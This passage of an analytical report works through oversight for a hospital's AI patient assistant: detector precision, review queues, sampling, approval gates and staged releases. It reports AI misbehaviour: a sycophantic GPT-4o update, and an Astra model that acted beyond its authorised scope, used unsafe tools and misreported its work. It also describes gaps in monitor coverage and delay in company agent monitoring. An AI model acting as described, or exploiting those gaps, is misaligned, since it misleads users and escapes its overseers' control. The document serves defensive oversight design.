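| Flagged by the detector | 45 | 999 | 1,044 | 4% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 40.5 | 50 | About 90 | 45% |

The detector classifies 98% of all replies correctly, but 96% of its flags are wrong because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Reading all 1,044 flags would take staff 6,264 minutes, almost nine days of review time for every day of traffic. The second check cuts this to 540 minutes but misses another 4.5 harmful replies, so the two stages together catch 81% of harmful replies.

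Reducing false alarms helps far more here than raising recall. Halving the detector's false-alarm rate would leave 545 flags, 8% of them real, while perfect recall would leave 1,049 flags, 5% of them real.

Serious incidents can be much rarer than one in a thousand. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote a letter about Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs of its models, in which the company had reported three security incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, the hospital's two checks would leave about 50 false alarms and less than one real case a day. The office also asked whether Anthropic can affirm that the three incidents are the only ones. The number of incidents found can't settle that, because it depends on the review's recall.

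The 81% figure assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose the hospital measured each check separately on all kinds of replies, and their errors overlap. If both miss the same five harmful replies, the second check misses none of the 45 it receives, and the pair catches 90%, compared with 80% if they miss entirely different ones. Overlap therefore has little effect on the recall of two checks in a row, and can even raise it.

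The filtering can become much less effective, though, if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag replies that correctly repeat a doctor's instruction to stop a drug. If the second check also flagged half of the detector's false alarms, staff would have to review about 540 cases a day, or four and a half days of work, instead of 90. The hospital can estimate the workload without assuming that the checks' errors are independent by measuring the second check on replies that the detector has already flagged.

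Shared blind spots do the most damage when the hospital adds a check to catch what the detector missed. If a second detector also read all 50,000 replies, with 90% recall and errors independent of the first detector's, only one harmful reply would go unflagged every two days. If it had the same blind spots as the first, five a day would still go unflagged. Two language models trained on similar text may well share some blind spots. A fixed rule that compares the drug names in a draft with the patient's chart is cruder, but it probably fails on different cases.

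### Grouping and ranking

Malomgré and Simoens group cases only after someone has confirmed them as breaches. Grouping the 90 unconfirmed cases as well would save time, since a reviewer who has just read one reply about repeat prescriptions can judge the next one faster. But the reviewer can't assume the rest of a group is harmless after reading only part of it. If one reply in a group of 12 is harmful, a reviewer who reads two at random will miss it 83% of the time. A confirmed failure in the group is a good reason to hold similar drafts, but two harmless replies are a poor reason to release the other ten, especially if the norm is severe.

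Malomgré and Simoens give no formula for combining their ranking signals, such as severity and novelty. One signal, "dangerous certainty", ranks a case higher the less doubt the evaluator had. That suits red-team findings, where the worst case is a confident mistake. But live replies that the system held because the evaluator was unsure all score zero, so the signal can't sort them.

The hospital could instead rank cases by the harm that a minute of review is likely to prevent:

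$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times w \times k}{m},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the flag is real, $w$ is the severity weight, $k$ is the number of patients at risk if nobody acts today, and $m$ is the number of minutes the review takes. Past verdicts on flags from the same trigger provide an estimate of $p$. Three invented cases show how the formula behaves:

| Case | $p$ | $w$ | $k$ | $m$ | Priority |
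|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinic address in many replies | 0.8 | 1 | 60 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Possible dose error | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Possible heart attack treated as routine | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

The address error comes first, which is reasonable if the dose can wait 12 minutes. But the formula puts the possible heart attack last, because it has no term for how quickly harm occurs. Cases with a short deadline need their own queue, which staff empty before they look at any ranking.

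Staff who work down a ranked list also neglect the cases at the bottom. They must read 40 dose-change drafts every day, which leaves time for only 80 other checks. Ten of the 90 flagged cases would then go unread each day, and they would tend to be the same sort. Reserving a few checks for a random draw from the bottom of the list would show whether those cases are ranked too low.

### What an incident card contains

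The reviewer should be able to decide from one screen. Malomgré and Simoens specify most of the data for such a card, such as the case, the evaluator's scores, the version in use and the time, but not its layout. A card for the hospital might look like this:

| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Draft held; patient has waited 14 minutes; decide within the hour |
| Conversation | All three messages, ending with a question about ibuprofen for back pain |
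| Draft | "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for back pain." |
| Evidence | Kidney disease in the patient's chart |
| Norm in question | Medicine advice must take account of the chart (severity 4 of 5) |
| Trigger | Poor audit coverage: $u_a$ is 0.95 and the limit is 0.6 |
| Evaluator's doubt | 0.22, with a limit of 0.30 |
| Similar cases | Three this week, one confirmed |
| Version | Assistant, evaluator and latest update batch |
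| Decision | Breach, no breach, or ask a clinician |

The status line matters because a held draft and a sent reply require different actions. If the reply has been sent, the first job is to contact the patient, before working out which norm the reply broke.

The card includes the whole conversation because a reply can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that work for hours or days: each step can be acceptable even though the sequence leads to something no one would approve. For its internal users, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence.

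The hospital could hide the assistant's explanation for its draft until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply methods from older safety-critical industries to an AI company that uses coding agents. They point out that a reviewer who reads an agent's reasons before or alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent and stop judging the code independently, even with plenty of time.

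Reviewers should also have to give a reason when they mark a case "no breach". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated flags on training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who see false alarms more than half the time will sometimes dismiss a real case, even before they get tired. If the hospital's staff dismissed 10% of real cases, about four of the day's 54 dismissals would be wrong. A colleague who spent 30 minutes a day rereading five dismissals would find a wrong one about every three days.

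### Sampling the replies that nobody flagged

Flags lead staff only to the harmful replies that the detector caught, so staff can't measure its recall from flags alone. To learn about the 9.5 harmful replies a day that get past the two checks, someone has to read replies that seemed fine.

Flags can also stop because the filters are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. rud.is adds that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. For those 11 months, the absence of flags was not evidence that the conversations were safe. A later search of the stored transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. A hospital that normally gets about 1,044 flags a day should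 treat a sudden drop as an alarm.

Suppose the hospital ignores the dose-change drafts and spends the 180 minutes left after the 90 flagged cases on a random sample of the 49,910 replies that passed both checks. Staff could read 30 of them and would find a harmful one about once every 175 days.

A sample with no failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. If $n$ randomly chosen cases contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it closely approximates the limit used earlier for coverage, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, when $n$ is about 30 or more.

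| Clean sample | Replies read | Highest plausible failure rate | Missed harmful replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 30 | 10% | 4,991 |
| 30 days | 900 | 0.33% | 166 |
| One year | 10,950 | 0.027% | 14 |

Even if staff check 900 unflagged replies and find nothing wrong, there could still be 166 harmful replies a day, though a manager who heard the result might reasonably relax.

Stratified sampling does better by dividing the replies into groups with different risks and sampling each at its own rate. The hospital already has two such groups:

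| Group | Replies a day | Harmful | With 30 checks a day, staff find one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then cleared by the second check | 954 | 4.5 | 7 days |
| Never flagged | 48,956 | 5 | 326 days |

Taking 20 replies from the first group and 10 from the second would turn up a harmful reply about every ten or eleven days, with no extra work. To estimate the total, the hospital multiplies each group's failure rate in the sample by the size of the group:

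$$\hat{H} = \sum_g N_g \frac{x_g}{n_g},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of replies a day in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number that staff read, and $x_g$ is the number of those that were harmful. The result is unstable for the second group. If staff read 300 never-flagged replies in a month and one was harmful, the formula would put that group's total at 163 a day when the true figure is five.

Nearly all the gain comes from the first group, so this sample mainly tests the second check. It still finds almost none of the detector's own misses. Sampling by situation helps only modestly. Even if all five of those misses were follow-up messages, checking 30 follow-ups a day would find one about every four months.

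The hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector. It could sample replies to patients who phoned, went to the emergency department or had a prescription corrected within the next few days. It could also use complaints. If one in 20 of the patients affected by the 9.5 replies missed each day complained, the hospital would hear of a missed harm about every two days. Both methods work only after the harm has happened, and both are more likely to find harm that someone notices. The small random sample is still worth keeping, because only it gives every unflagged reply a chance of review.

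### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

AI companies face a similar problem when their own staff use AI agents to write code and run experiments. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an automated monitor flags agent activity, software filters and summarises the flags, and a few people review the results.

Carlucci and colleagues compiled figures that AI companies had published by spring 2026. At OpenAI, one model monitored about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and a person reviewed flagged cases about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. Over five months, the system passed on roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or nearly seven a day. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) for the company's pipeline, which sends people about 30 summaries a week. By August the figure was about 50 agent sessions a week, according to rud.is.

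Those numbers are small compared with the hospital's 90 cases a day. A low volume can mean that the filters are precise or that they discard real incidents, and nobody can tell which without sampling what they discarded.

Anthropic also monitors different kinds of traffic at different rates. In the figures that rud.is reproduces, one monitor read 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of the rest. Overall recall can't exceed the share of traffic the monitor reads. If a monitor detects 90% of the incidents in the traffic it reads, but reads only a quarter of the traffic, it catches 22.5% of all incidents. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if the monitor samples each call independently, an incident would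 have to span about 350 calls for the monitor to have an even chance of reading at least one of them.

Sampling the riskiest traffic most heavily is sensible, and the hospital would do the same with medicine questions. But this relies on knowing in advance where the risk is, and Anthropic's incidents happened outside the traffic considered riskiest. In its August post, Anthropic says it has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models.

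Both companies have also added monitors that act before a person does. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that detects when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, the company had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. That user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a hospital might prefer to send such alerts to someone else.

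### What a delay costs

Thirty minutes is fast for human review, but the assistant sends more than 1,000 replies in that time. If a faulty update gave the wrong clinic address to every patient who asked about an appointment, about 400 of them would receive it before anyone saw the first flag.

OpenAI also starts measuring the delay only when an interaction ends. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first minute, a person may not see it for eight and a half hours. A correct command to stop an agent can then arrive too late, as Carlucci and colleagues describe. The signal may reach the person late, or the person may see the problem at once but have to wait for the organisation's procedure. In coding work, the monitor's warning can arrive after a colleague has merged the agent's code.

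Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so they identify ways delay could defeat a control but don't show how often it does. Their reasoning still implies that the hospital's software has to hold a reply if harm can occur before a person would normally see the flag, because later review can't protect that patient. This applies to dose changes but not to most appointment replies.

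A 2026 case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had far longer delays. The access took place in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report in September. Detection, which runs from the event until the responsible organisation knows about it, took between 32 and 91 days, judging by the months alone. Escalation, in which people who know about an incident pass it to those who have to act on it, took between one and 60 days.

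Better monitoring could have shortened only the first interval. The second depends on who is responsible for reporting and how long they have. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the regulator, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Yet Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks don't name anyone responsible for making that report.

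The hospital could record five timestamps on every card: when the reply went out or the system held it, when the software raised a flag, when a person first opened the case, when someone confirmed the breach, and when those affected heard about it. The longest gap shows which step to fix. A late flag calls for a better trigger, and a flagged case that waits too long to be opened calls for better filtering or more staff.

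### From an incident to a norm, a test or a fix

The reviewer's verdict determines what happens to the case next:

| What the reviewer finds | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| The reply breaks an existing norm | A verified breach, which leads to a fix and a regression test |
| The reply is harmful but breaks no norm | A new norm |
| The reply is fine, but the system held it | A proposed change to a trigger or threshold |
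| The reply is fine, but no strategy tests such cases | A seed for strategy C |

The ibuprofen draft breaks an existing norm, so it goes for repair along with the earlier confirmed case. Meanwhile, Strategy C can replace ibuprofen with similar painkillers, and kidney disease with other conditions, to test how far the failure extends. A fix based on the original message alone might only teach the system to refuse questions about ibuprofen.

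If no norm had covered the case, the reviewer would have had to record it as compliant, however dangerous it was. The card therefore needs a way to report harm without naming a norm. Once operators add a norm for that harm, the software should recheck logged replies against it, since reviewers may have cleared similar ones under the old rules.

False alarms need more caution. Staff receive about 50 harmless held replies every day, so a single one is a poor reason to loosen a threshold. The hospital should collect a group of them before testing a new threshold on logged replies, and it should include known breaches in the test.

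OpenAI took a similar approach with its long-running model. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen in internal use, and replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original action, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect.

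The same randomness affects the hospital's regression tests. If the assistant gives the bad ibuprofen advice in one run out of five, a single test will pass 80% of the time even with no fix. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The hospital should first replay the incident on the unrepaired version to learn how often it fails, then use that rate to choose the number of runs.

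## Approving a change before release

Suppose the hospital's refinement team has written a fix for the bad advice about ibuprofen. The fix checks any draft that recommends that kind of painkiller against the patient's chart. Before the fix reaches patients, someone who didn't write it has to approve the update batch that contains it. That person has about 30 minutes to decide, so the decision depends heavily on what the approval record contains.

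### The approval record

In the Flywheel design, an update batch already links to the breaches that prompted it, the version it builds on and its test results. An approver also needs to know whom the change affects, what nobody has tested and how to undo it. A record for the ibuprofen fix might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| What changes | The system holds drafts that recommend an anti-inflammatory painkiller if the chart shows kidney disease |
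| Breaches it answers | Two, with links to both conversations |
| Versions | Builds on version 41 and becomes version 42 |
| Missed harm | Lets through 2 of 100 harmful test drafts, down from 18 |
| Wrongful blocking | Holds 6 of 300 sound test drafts, up from 3 |
| Patients affected | About 400 replies a day mention such a painkiller |
| Known gaps | No tests on follow-up messages |
| Way to undo it | Return to version 41, which brings the ibuprofen failure back |
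| People | The author, the tester and the approver |

The first row should come from the settings, because an author's summary can leave out changes. Malomgré and Simoens describe a warfarin batch that blocks "stop taking" and makes four other changes, three of which require clinician review for medication questions in different states of evidence. An approver who read only the summary "stops unsupported warfarin advice" would miss most of these changes.

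The record needs to show both how many harmful drafts the fix stops and how many sound drafts it wrongly holds, because a fix that blocked every draft would let no harm through. The ibuprofen fix wrongly holds three more of the 300 sound drafts, or 1%. On 400 replies a day, that is about four extra drafts held and 24 minutes of checking, though with counts this small the true number of drafts could be between one and twelve. If the fix applied to all 50,000 replies, 1% would be 500 drafts and 3,000 minutes of checking a day.

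A replay of logged drafts, like the one for testing thresholds, would also expose unintended side effects, such as appointment replies being held. It can't show whether the new decisions are right, so the approver should read a few of the changed drafts. Reading three would take 18 of the 30 minutes.

### Tests and signatures

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file, since changing a single character makes the check fail. A signature therefore protects a batch from forgery and alteration after approval, but a batch with a bad fix can still have a valid signature.

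Malomgré and Simoens allow a batch to go live only if its signature is valid, the required regression evidence is present and its parent version fits the permitted upgrade path. This rule could admit a batch whose evidence shows a failure. Their description of the refinement role requires a batch to pass the required checks and approvals, and the hospital should write "passed" into the rule its software enforces.

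A passed test is evidence that this version handled the tested cases correctly, and anyone can run it again. A human signature adds evidence that a named person judged the tests relevant, accepted the known gaps and took responsibility for the release. Tests can catch errors that a person would miss by reading, such as three wrong decisions among 50,000, but a reviewer can notice that the tests cover the wrong cases. The signature adds nothing to the test result if software signs every batch that passes, and it adds little if a person signs out of habit.

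The author and the approver should also be different people. In the Flywheel's protocol, the refinement team writes the fix, tests it and produces the signed batch, and the rule doesn't require a signer other than the author. Someone who wrote a fix with ibuprofen in mind will probably test it on ibuprofen. The verification team could keep some cases from the same failure family hidden from the author and test the fix on those.

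When software writes the fixes, keeping author and approver separate also depends on where the hospital keeps the keys, because the program must not be able to use an approver's key. In the strictest oversight mode, reviewers may change a batch, but a reviewer who does so becomes one of its authors, so the tests have to run again and somebody else has to sign.

### What the spatial demonstration checked

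In the Flywheel paper's most detailed example of a regression check, which does not involve patients, Malomgré and Simoens used a learned safety score over a three-dimensional cube. The score should be high only near a path taken by an expert. On a grid of 8,000 cells, it was correctly high in 783 cells near the path and wrongly high in 4,927 cells farther away.

Each fix lowers the score around one faulty point. At distance $d$ from that point, it subtracts

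$$e^{-d^2/(2\beta^2)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how widely the fix spreads. A wide fix can remove many faulty cells at once but may damage good ones nearby. Before adding a fix to a batch, the planning software therefore calculated its effect on every good cell. If the batch would take more than 0.10 off any of them, the software narrowed the fix or rejected it.

The first round, with 87 fixes, cut the number of faulty cells from 4,927 to 412. After 12 rounds, no faulty cells remained on the grid and all 783 good cells had survived. The software had installed 739 fixes and rejected 12.

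The number of rounds depends on the set-up. An appendix compares this planner with one that gives every fix the same width. That test used slightly different data and allowed at most 60 fixes a round, rather than the main run's 200. The planner took 16 rounds, and the fixed-width version hadn't finished after 25.

The check covers only the sampled grid, and Malomgré and Simoens say that it guarantees nothing about the space between grid points. Their results suggest that this gap matters. Before the last round, the count of remaining flaws was down to five, but the next search, which also sampled between grid points, found 96 faulty points, most of them presumably off the grid. The paper reports no further search after the last batch.

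"Preserved" is also a weak standard here, because a good cell starts with a score of at least 0.87, judging by the paper's formula, and counts as preserved as long as it stays above 0.005. The 0.10 limit applies to each batch separately, so a cell's score could drop a little with every batch and end up near zero. The hospital could let wrongful blocking build up in the same way if it compared each batch only with the one before.

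The paper prints a sample batch from this demonstration. The batch's evidence is 60 fixes installed, three rejected and 142 faulty points that the planner *predicted* the fixes would cover. The batch omits the number of good cells that survived, and it has no field for the breaches it addresses, although the paper's general format requires one. Its roll-out data are empty. In place of a signature it has "regression-verified", which is a test result and doesn't identify a signer.

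The sample may be abbreviated for print, but in the demonstrations as described, software builds and applies each batch with no step where a person approves it. Malomgré and Simoens called the same loop "human-in-the-loop" in their earlier vision paper. The demonstrations show that the release machinery runs, but not whether a person could make a sound decision from the records it produces.

### Limits on what a fix may cost

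Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a loop with a stricter gate. It attacks a language model, retrains the model on the attacks that worked and tests the result. Software then decides whether the new version replaces the old one. The standard gate has three conditions:

$$A_{\text{new}} < A_{\text{current}}, \qquad C_{\text{new}} \ge C_0 - 3, \qquad I_{\text{new}} \ge I_0 - 3.$$

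Here $A$ is the percentage of attacks that succeed, $C$ is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and $I$ is its score for following instructions. The subscript 0 refers to the original model, before any repairs. Each condition applies separately, so a version that loses more than 3 points on either $C$ or $I$ is rejected, however much safer it is. If several versions pass, the loop selects the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, the loop keeps the current model and stops.

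Comparing each new version with the original model prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to stay within 3 points of the previous one, 12 rounds could lower the score by up to 36 points.

In one case, a retrained version of the model Qwen followed the instructions in 46 of 50 test prompts, compared with 49 for the original. It failed the gate because of this drop of 6 percentage points. After further training, a later version followed the instructions in 48 prompts and passed, while the success rate of one difficult type of attack fell from 26% to 4%.

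The rejected and accepted results differed by two prompts. With 50 prompts, a 3-point limit allows the new version to fail at most one more prompt than the original. A model whose true success rate had fallen from 98% to 94% would pass this check about 42% of the time, and one that hadn't changed would fail it about 8% of the time. A hospital that used the same limit would need to test with many more prompts.

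The choice of measure can matter as much as the limit. On the full instruction-following test, the retrained DeepSeek model lost 2.1 points when scored by individual instructions and 3.3 when scored by whole prompts. A gate also can't block losses in abilities it doesn't test, such as the retrained Ministral model's drop from 71.2% to 66.2% on graduate-level science questions.

Across four models, the average success rate of an attack that adapts over several turns fell from 86% to 31%, even though neither the training nor the gate had used that attack. The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Zheng and colleagues note that some of the gate's test questions also appear in the final evaluation, and that single runs can't establish statistical significance.

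### How many fixes to approve at once

The hospital can review ten fixes one at a time in 300 minutes or as one batch in 90. These times fit about 23 minutes per approval plus about 7 minutes per fix. Suppose each approved fix has a 1% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others, and that undoing a batch removes every fix in it.

| How the hospital groups ten fixes | Review minutes | Chance that a batch contains a fault | Fixes removed if staff undo it | Good fixes lost per ten, on average |
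|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten batches of one | 300 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Five batches of two | 183 | 2.0% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Two batches of five | 113 | 4.9% | 5 | 0.39 |
| One batch of ten | 90 | 9.6% | 10 | 0.86 |

The chance that at least one of the ten fixes is faulty is 9.6% however the hospital groups them. Rolling back a larger batch removes more good fixes along with the bad one, which again exposes patients to failures that the hospital had already repaired.

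Judged on staff time alone, the large batch is better. Even if a fault meant reviewing all ten fixes again one at a time, the batch would take only 119 minutes on average. But this assumes that reviewers find as many faults in 9 minutes per fix as they do in 30. If the quicker review doubled the fault rate to 2%, the chance of a fault in a batch of ten would rise to 18%.

Large batches also delay repairs. Last month's 35 failure families would produce 35 fixes, so the first fix in a batch of ten would wait about eight days for the other nine. Mixing classes adds work, because one dose fix would put nine appointment fixes through the strictest approval process.

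The hospital could review the five severe fixes from strategy C individually and the other 30 in batches of five, grouped by class. That would take 490 minutes a month, or about 16 minutes a day. Reviewing all 35 individually would take 35 minutes a day. The difference is about three draft checks, so there is little reason to put a severe fix in a large batch.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

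OpenAI has published its reasons for two decisions that show how an approver can weigh good results against bad ones. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). It soon withdrew the update.

In an account dated 2 May, OpenAI said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

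The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. They were concerned about tone and style, but the hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. If any vague unease could block a release, the company would probably also block many harmless updates.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, proposed, among other remedies, letting more users test models before release. More testers of the same kind might not have helped, since those in the trial liked the update. A hospital that asked patients to rate a model's replies could make the same mistake, because patients may well prefer to be told that their symptoms are nothing to worry about.

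In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

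Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An average score can hide this trade-off. If persistence rose by 10 points while scope and honest reporting each fell by 4, the average of the three would still go up.

Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had tested the qualities that got worse and let those results block the release. It is less clear whether it had set a passing threshold beforehand, because neither CBS News nor Digital Trends reports a score or a threshold. The company was also under unusual pressure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that it apologised that same week for hacking Australian government websites. Without that pressure, the same test results might not have stopped the launch.

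A model can keep running after its release is blocked. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that most of the company's recent incidents occurred in internal evaluations, and that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing this model internally. At the hospital, a rejected version should lose access to patients' charts even if it no longer sends replies.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company made it about its own product. The principle that a change's author shouldn't approve it also applies to companies, because two employees who check each other's work may still share an employer that wants to launch. If a vendor writes the hospital's fixes, the approver should be someone the vendor doesn't pay.

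### Writing the blocking criteria first

An approver who sees the results before choosing the criteria can nearly always find a reason to release. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what will stop a batch:

| Subject | The batch stops if |
|---|---|
| Missed harm | A breach that it claims to fix still gets through |
| Severe norms | It fails a regression test for a norm of severity 4 or 5, whatever else improves |
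| Wrongful blocking | It would wrongly hold more than 20 extra replies a day |
| Accumulated blocking | Wrongly held replies have risen by more than 60 a day since a fixed reference version |
| Testers' concerns | A tester has recorded a concern that nobody has examined |
| Evidence | Part of the approval record is blank |

Twenty extra replies would take 120 minutes to check, a sixth of the day's review time. Three batches at that limit would use up the allowance for accumulated blocking, and the next would have to restore some of it.

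The row on testers' concerns covers problems that have no measure yet, like sycophancy in 2025. After that episode, according to the journalist Carl Franzen, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block an update. An ordinary vote doesn't let a minority block one. Apache Magpie's *Release-management workflow* describes a software release process in which an AI agent issues the commands and people decide. By default, a release needs a 72-hour vote with at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against. This rule is clear and fixed in advance, but it would let three satisfied testers outvote a worried one.

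At the hospital, a recorded concern could instead pause the batch for two working days. The tester supplies an example, and the team tries to turn it into a test. If they can't, two people who didn't write the fix decide and record their reasons. The time limit keeps a vague worry from blocking a repair indefinitely.

Some criteria will turn out to be wrong. Two operators should be able to change a criterion if they give a written reason, but the new version should apply only to batches that haven't yet been tested. When a severe failure can't wait for approval, the hospital can hold every reply of the affected kind until the fix has met the criteria. For the ibuprofen failure, checking all 400 painkiller replies would take 2,400 minutes a day, so the temporary hold should cover only patients whose charts show kidney disease.

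## Releasing a change in stages

Once the approver has signed the ibuprofen fix, the hospital could send version 42 to every patient at once. The design by Malomgré and Simoens calls for a staged release instead, but sets no sizes, durations or limits for the stages. The hospital could also add two stages before the canary, in which no patient receives anything from the new version:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who may advance it | What stops it automatically |
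|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on old cases | Changed decisions on known messages | New kinds of message | Software, which passes the results to the approver | A failed blocking criterion |
| Shadow running | Decisions and delays on today's messages | What patients do next | One operator | Timeouts, or far more changed decisions than in the replay |
| Canary (5% of traffic) | How patients and staff respond | Rare harm and small groups | One operator who didn't write the fix | Clearly worse results than the old version's |
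| Wider release (50%) | Rarer harm and the load on staff | Attacks that start later | Two operators | The same limits, or more review work than staff can do |
| Full release | Problems that appear only at full load | Small rises in harm, because no comparison group remains | It is the last stage | A sudden change in the daily totals |

Software may stop a release at any stage, but only people may extend it to more patients. A mistaken stop can cause harm by delaying a good fix, but operators can restart the stage once they find the mistake.

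### Replay and shadow running

The results of the replay go into the approval record, so this stage ends before anyone signs.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a much larger replay. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It counts undesirable behaviour in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release, then checks the forecast against real traffic once the model is released. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5.

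The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecasts of direction were better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 part of the study, the replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time when the behaviour's rate changed by at least half.

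With an error of that size, a replay might forecast harm in 0.1% of replies when the true rate was 0.15%. If the hospital had replaced its whole model, patients would receive 25 more harmful replies a day than expected. OpenAI also says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or one reply every four days at the hospital.

The ibuprofen fix is easier to replay because it changes only what happens to the drafts. The hospital can run the same draft through versions 41 and 42 and list every decision that differs. But if version 42 had held a reply, the patient might have phoned or asked again, and the log can't show that.

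Shadow running applies the same comparison to today's messages. The new version scores each draft, but only the old version's decision takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for software that controls computer networks, and calculates the difference in predicted risk between the two versions' choices:

$$\Delta = \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{new}}) - \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{live}}),$$

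where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action that each version chooses and $\hat{C}$ predicts the cost of an action. A positive value means that the new version looks riskier. The shadow stage continues until the score is stable across different conditions, including failures of network links.

At the hospital, $\hat{C}$ can't come from the evaluator that the batch is changing, because the new version would be evaluating its own decisions. People or a separate judge have to assess the drafts on which the two versions disagree. Both versions run on all 50,000 drafts, so if the new one wrongly blocked 500 more a day, one day of shadow running would be enough to find the extra blocks. The canary is still needed to show what happens after a reply is sent or withheld.

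### How long a canary has to run

A canary compares two groups of patients, one on the new version and one on the old. The number of replies that each group needs depends on the smallest change the hospital wants to detect. If $p_1$ is the old rate and $p_2$ is the higher rate, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

A significance level of 5% allows a false alarm in one test out of 20 when the versions are equally good, and gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. A power of 80% means the test detects a real rise of the chosen size four times out of five, and gives $z_{\beta} = 0.84$. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

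Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 2% of replies and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 3%. Each group needs $7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0291)/0.01^2$, or about 3,820 replies. At 5% of traffic, the canary handles 2,500 replies a day, so collecting enough takes about 1.5 days.

| Rise to detect | Replies in each group | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks from 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 1.5 |
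| Harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 9.4 |
| Wrongful blocks from 2% to 2.04% | 1.94 million | 777 |

Harm takes longer to measure because it is rare. In 9.4 days, the old version would produce only about 24 harmful replies in its group, and chance can move a count that small by a third. The last row corresponds to the approval criterion of at most 20 extra wrongful holds a day. No practical canary can check that criterion, so the hospital has to rely on replay and shadow running, where both versions judge the same drafts.

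The formula also assumes that the hospital knows which replies are harmful. Reading all 47,000 replies in the two groups would take more than a year of its review time. If it relied on the two automated checks described earlier alone, which together catch 81% of harmful replies and wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless ones, each group would need about 53,000 replies, or 21 days. People already read the flagged cases, and using their judgments removes the false alarms and reduces the requirement to about 29,000 replies per group, or 11.6 days.

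### Looking at the results every day

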